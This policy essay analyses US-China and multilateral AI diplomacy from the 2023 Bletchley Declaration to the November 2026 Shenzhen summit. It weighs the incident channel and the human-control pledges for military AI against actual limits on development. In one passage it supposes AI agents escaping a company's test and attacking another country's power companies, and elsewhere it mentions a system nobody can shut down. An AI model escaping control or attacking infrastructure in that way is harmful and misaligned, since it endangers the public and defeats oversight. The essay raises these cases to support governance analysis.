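In November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate in identifying the risks. The declaration isn't binding, and its promises are too general for anyone to tell whether a government has broken them. Its main practical results were more summits and an international scientific report on AI safety. The day after the declaration was signed, ten governments and the EU backed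 government testing of new models before release, but China did not join them.

The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to limiting development. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds, and no government committed to enforcing them.

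Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two leaders were more specific in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. This limit on the use of AI was easy to accept, since neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. Neither side can verify it without access to the other's command systems. It also covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still detect the supposed attack, estimate its size and recommend a response to a president with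 ten minutes to decide.

### Paris, the United Nations and Shanghai

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed it along with about 60 other governments and organisations, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain, by contrast, said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security.

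The statement the United States refused to sign set no limits on AI, so the refusal didn't block any. A year later in New Delhi, the Trump administration joined China and dozens of other governments in endorsing a summit declaration. That text was also voluntary, and Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration seems willing to sign statements about AI as long as they don't lead to rules.

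The United Nations has set up two bodies that include every region. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Under its resolution, both bodies cover only non-military matters and the panel may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach. The UN scheduled the first full session of the Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each session is meant to produce a summary by the chairs rather than rules.

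A panel like this could still help a later agreement, because governments that can't agree on what AI systems can do will find it hard to agree on limits. The climate panel has given governments a shared assessment of the science since 1988. But its reports have not made governments cut emissions, and the UN's AI panel has no access to the frontier models that companies keep private.

In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has presented the organisation mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate rules. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global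 South, according to Asia Times (2026).

The proposal would not cap frontier models, and the United States is unlikely to join. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China prefers forums where it can expect many supporters. The Trump administration will talk to China directly but does not want any forum to have authority over American companies, so bilateral talks were the only format both governments would use in 2026.

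### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two countries promised to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments meant different things by this phrase. Liu (2026) compares their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concludes that the Americans were presenting a set of deals while the Chinese were presenting a doctrine, and that the ambiguity suited both.

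Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing on the subject, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The specialists Stanford's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much to expect from the new consultation channels. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and argued that the meeting had given the two countries a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI.

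On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning a formal AI dialogue. The report came between the release of Kimi K3 and Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot had copied an American model. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. The Americans therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to talk.

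### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had held one in Geneva 28 months earlier, a gap several times as long as the American lead in AI.

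Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went into the September talks wanting an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed, the American one in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

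| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
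| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The substantive parts of the texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. This makes the dialogue and the channel the most solid results of the three years, although they are political promises and not a treaty.

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Since the American term covers all AI, an "SI incident" could be anything from a malfunctioning customer-service bot to a system that nobody can shut down. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

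China's list also includes a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum is separate from the AI items but might be just as relevant to AI, because officers would probably use a military channel first if an autonomous drone or warship did something alarming.

The United States soon set limits on the dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies it was chairing, not to govern AI. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to the headline of Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

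### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose in more detail. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. These aims were more ambitious than those in the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. If engineers from both countries compared how they test models for hacking skills, for example, that would be a first step towards shared testing standards.

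The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced two new claims about AI, and both came from the American side.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) words this slightly differently. Neither gives details, so the guardrails could be almost anything, including the channel the two governments had already announced. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

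The other, more specific claim is that the leaders agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, which Bessent announced in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

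The first version, which covers "any" military decision, would be very restrictive. Ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow, and the rule could forbid a modern system that used AI to do the same. The second version would forbid very little, because a human already starts every major operation. A general who approved a plan and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets would arguably comply.

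China's account leaves unclear which version is right and whether there was an agreement at all. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, while using "the two sides agreed" for an action plan on the general relationship, and it does not mention military AI. Voice of America reported that every written statement released after the talks omitted the military understanding. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) analyzes the text that the two leaders issued with Putin that day and does not list AI among the text's points.

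Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since the idea is close to what Xi says in public and China had accepted similar wording about nuclear weapons in Lima two years earlier. But neither government wrote down the Shenzhen promise, as both had done in Lima. An oral understanding is easier to forget in a crisis, and the officers who would have to follow it cannot look it up. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

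The record of the United States and China on multilateral rules for military AI is another reason for caution. In 2023 both endorsed a modest call for responsible military use at a conference in The Hague. At the second conference, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the outcome but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, both declined to sign, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did so.

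### Did the November dialogue take place?

The November round of U.S.-China AI talks probably did not take place as a separate meeting, although the evidence is mostly a lack of reports. On 17 November the round was still to come, and the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview the next day mentions a round of the dialogue, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced one. In September, Chinese state media had reported the AI talks almost immediately, so the lack of reports in November is some evidence that no separate round took place.

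Officials may still have met. They had reasons to talk quietly, and several senior officials were in Shenzhen at the same time. The governments could also claim they kept their promise, because their texts required only an "exchange" and the two presidents did talk about AI. But in a few minutes at a summit that also covered tariffs, Taiwan and oil shipments, the presidents could not have done the work Bessent had described, because comparing tests for dangerous models takes technical staff and several days.

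Most of what followed was competition. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He insisted that the military understanding was unrelated to that competition. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the improved relationship.

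Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unresolved issues were tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The meeting would be an easy opportunity to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, since doing so would take only one sentence.

### Where the results stand on the ladder

States have so far not agreed to cap AI development, the strongest measure in a range that starts with an incident hotline.

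| Result | Form | Accepted by both? | Can anyone check it? | Place on the ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed statement | Yes | No, too general | Exchange of information |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | One meeting, no joint text | Yes | Nothing to check | Exchange of information |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Matching accounts of a summit | Yes | No | Limit on use |
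| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed statement | China only | No, too general | Exchange of information, at most |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | China supports both, US voted against the panel's members | Yes, through public reports and meetings | Exchange of information |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal | China only | Nothing to check yet | Exchange of information |
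| Beijing meeting, May 2026 | Discussion | Nothing on AI to accept | Nothing to check | Below the hotline |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Matching official lists | Yes | Only whether officials meet | Exchange of information |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Matching official lists | Yes | Partly, by sending test messages | Hotline |
| "Guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | Unclear | No | Unknown |
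| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Only the US has said so | No | Limit on use, if China confirms it |

The two limits on military use rank highest on the ladder, but they are also among the hardest promises to check. The incident channel requires the least of the American and Chinese governments, and either could find out in an afternoon whether the other answers. The two governments have not agreed on shared testing standards, although these would be easier to check than limits on military use and would not require anyone to slow down. They have agreed to whatever required little of them at the time, rather than moving up the ladder in order.

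### Small steps towards limits

Optimists usually start with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers agreed on it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they signed SALT I. Optimists argue that officials who exchange harmless messages learn each other's procedures and which assurances prove true, and can then try something harder.

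The hotline was also useful in itself. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only there to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

An AI channel could similarly let Washington tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if an American company's agents escaped from a test and started attacking Chinese power companies. Beijing would have more trouble believing this than Moscow did in 1967, when nearby Soviet ships could watch the aircraft. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so a convincing warning would have to include details China could use at once, such as the addresses of the machines involved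 and a way to block them.

A hotline between governments is also of little use if the company that caused an incident has not yet told its own government. Even California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and no federal law requires them to tell Washington faster.

Almost nine years passed between the US-Soviet hotline and the first limits on nuclear missiles, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile more than tripled in that time. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, it would grow to roughly 4,000 times as much in nine years. Growth will probably slow before then, but if superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect, limits on AI that took as long as the nuclear ones would come far too late.

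It is also unclear how much the hotline contributed to the later treaties. Fear after the Cuban crisis probably led to both the hotline and the test ban, and satellites did much to make SALT I possible. The summer's hacking incidents may have had a similar but smaller effect in 2026, giving both governments a reason to want a channel without persuading either to slow down.

### Small steps instead of limits

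The more sceptical reading is that talks ease the pressure on leaders to accept real restrictions by giving them something to announce. For example, within days of creating the dialogue, the Trump administration declared that it must not lead to global governance. The administration also announced guardrails without specifying what they would be, at a summit where the president argued against global rules. Both governments can now point to the dialogue when the public is worried, whether or not any meetings take place.

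Talks can only replace limits that governments would otherwise have accepted, and it is hard to find any. Trump opposed guardrails before the September summit, and Beijing had never offered to cap its own development. Without the dialogue, there would probably have been no agreement at all. The argument that talks replace limits would be stronger if the two governments were negotiating a joint limit and one side proposed more dialogue instead.

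History between the two countries also suggests that small steps don't last. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a regular dialogue and a hotline to support the deal. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell, though the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Communication has also failed when the two sides most needed it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

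A dispute over Taiwan could easily disrupt the AI dialogue, since Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen just after AI. The Soviet Union and the United States had disputes at least as bitter, but they mostly kept them separate from arms control talks. Washington and Beijing have so far tied their AI talks to trade talks, with the Treasury secretary in charge on the American side. This gets AI onto the agenda at every summit, but a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks.

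If the dialogue is a step towards limits, officials will probably define a reportable incident, name the people who answer the line and compare some safety tests during 2027. If it is a substitute for limits, the announcements will continue without any of these steps. The missing November round is slight evidence that it is a substitute, but two months is a short time to judge a diplomatic process.

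Comparing tests would be the most informative sign, because a limit on capabilities needs a measurement that both governments accept. The conflicting estimates for DeepSeek's V4 suggest that they don't have one yet.
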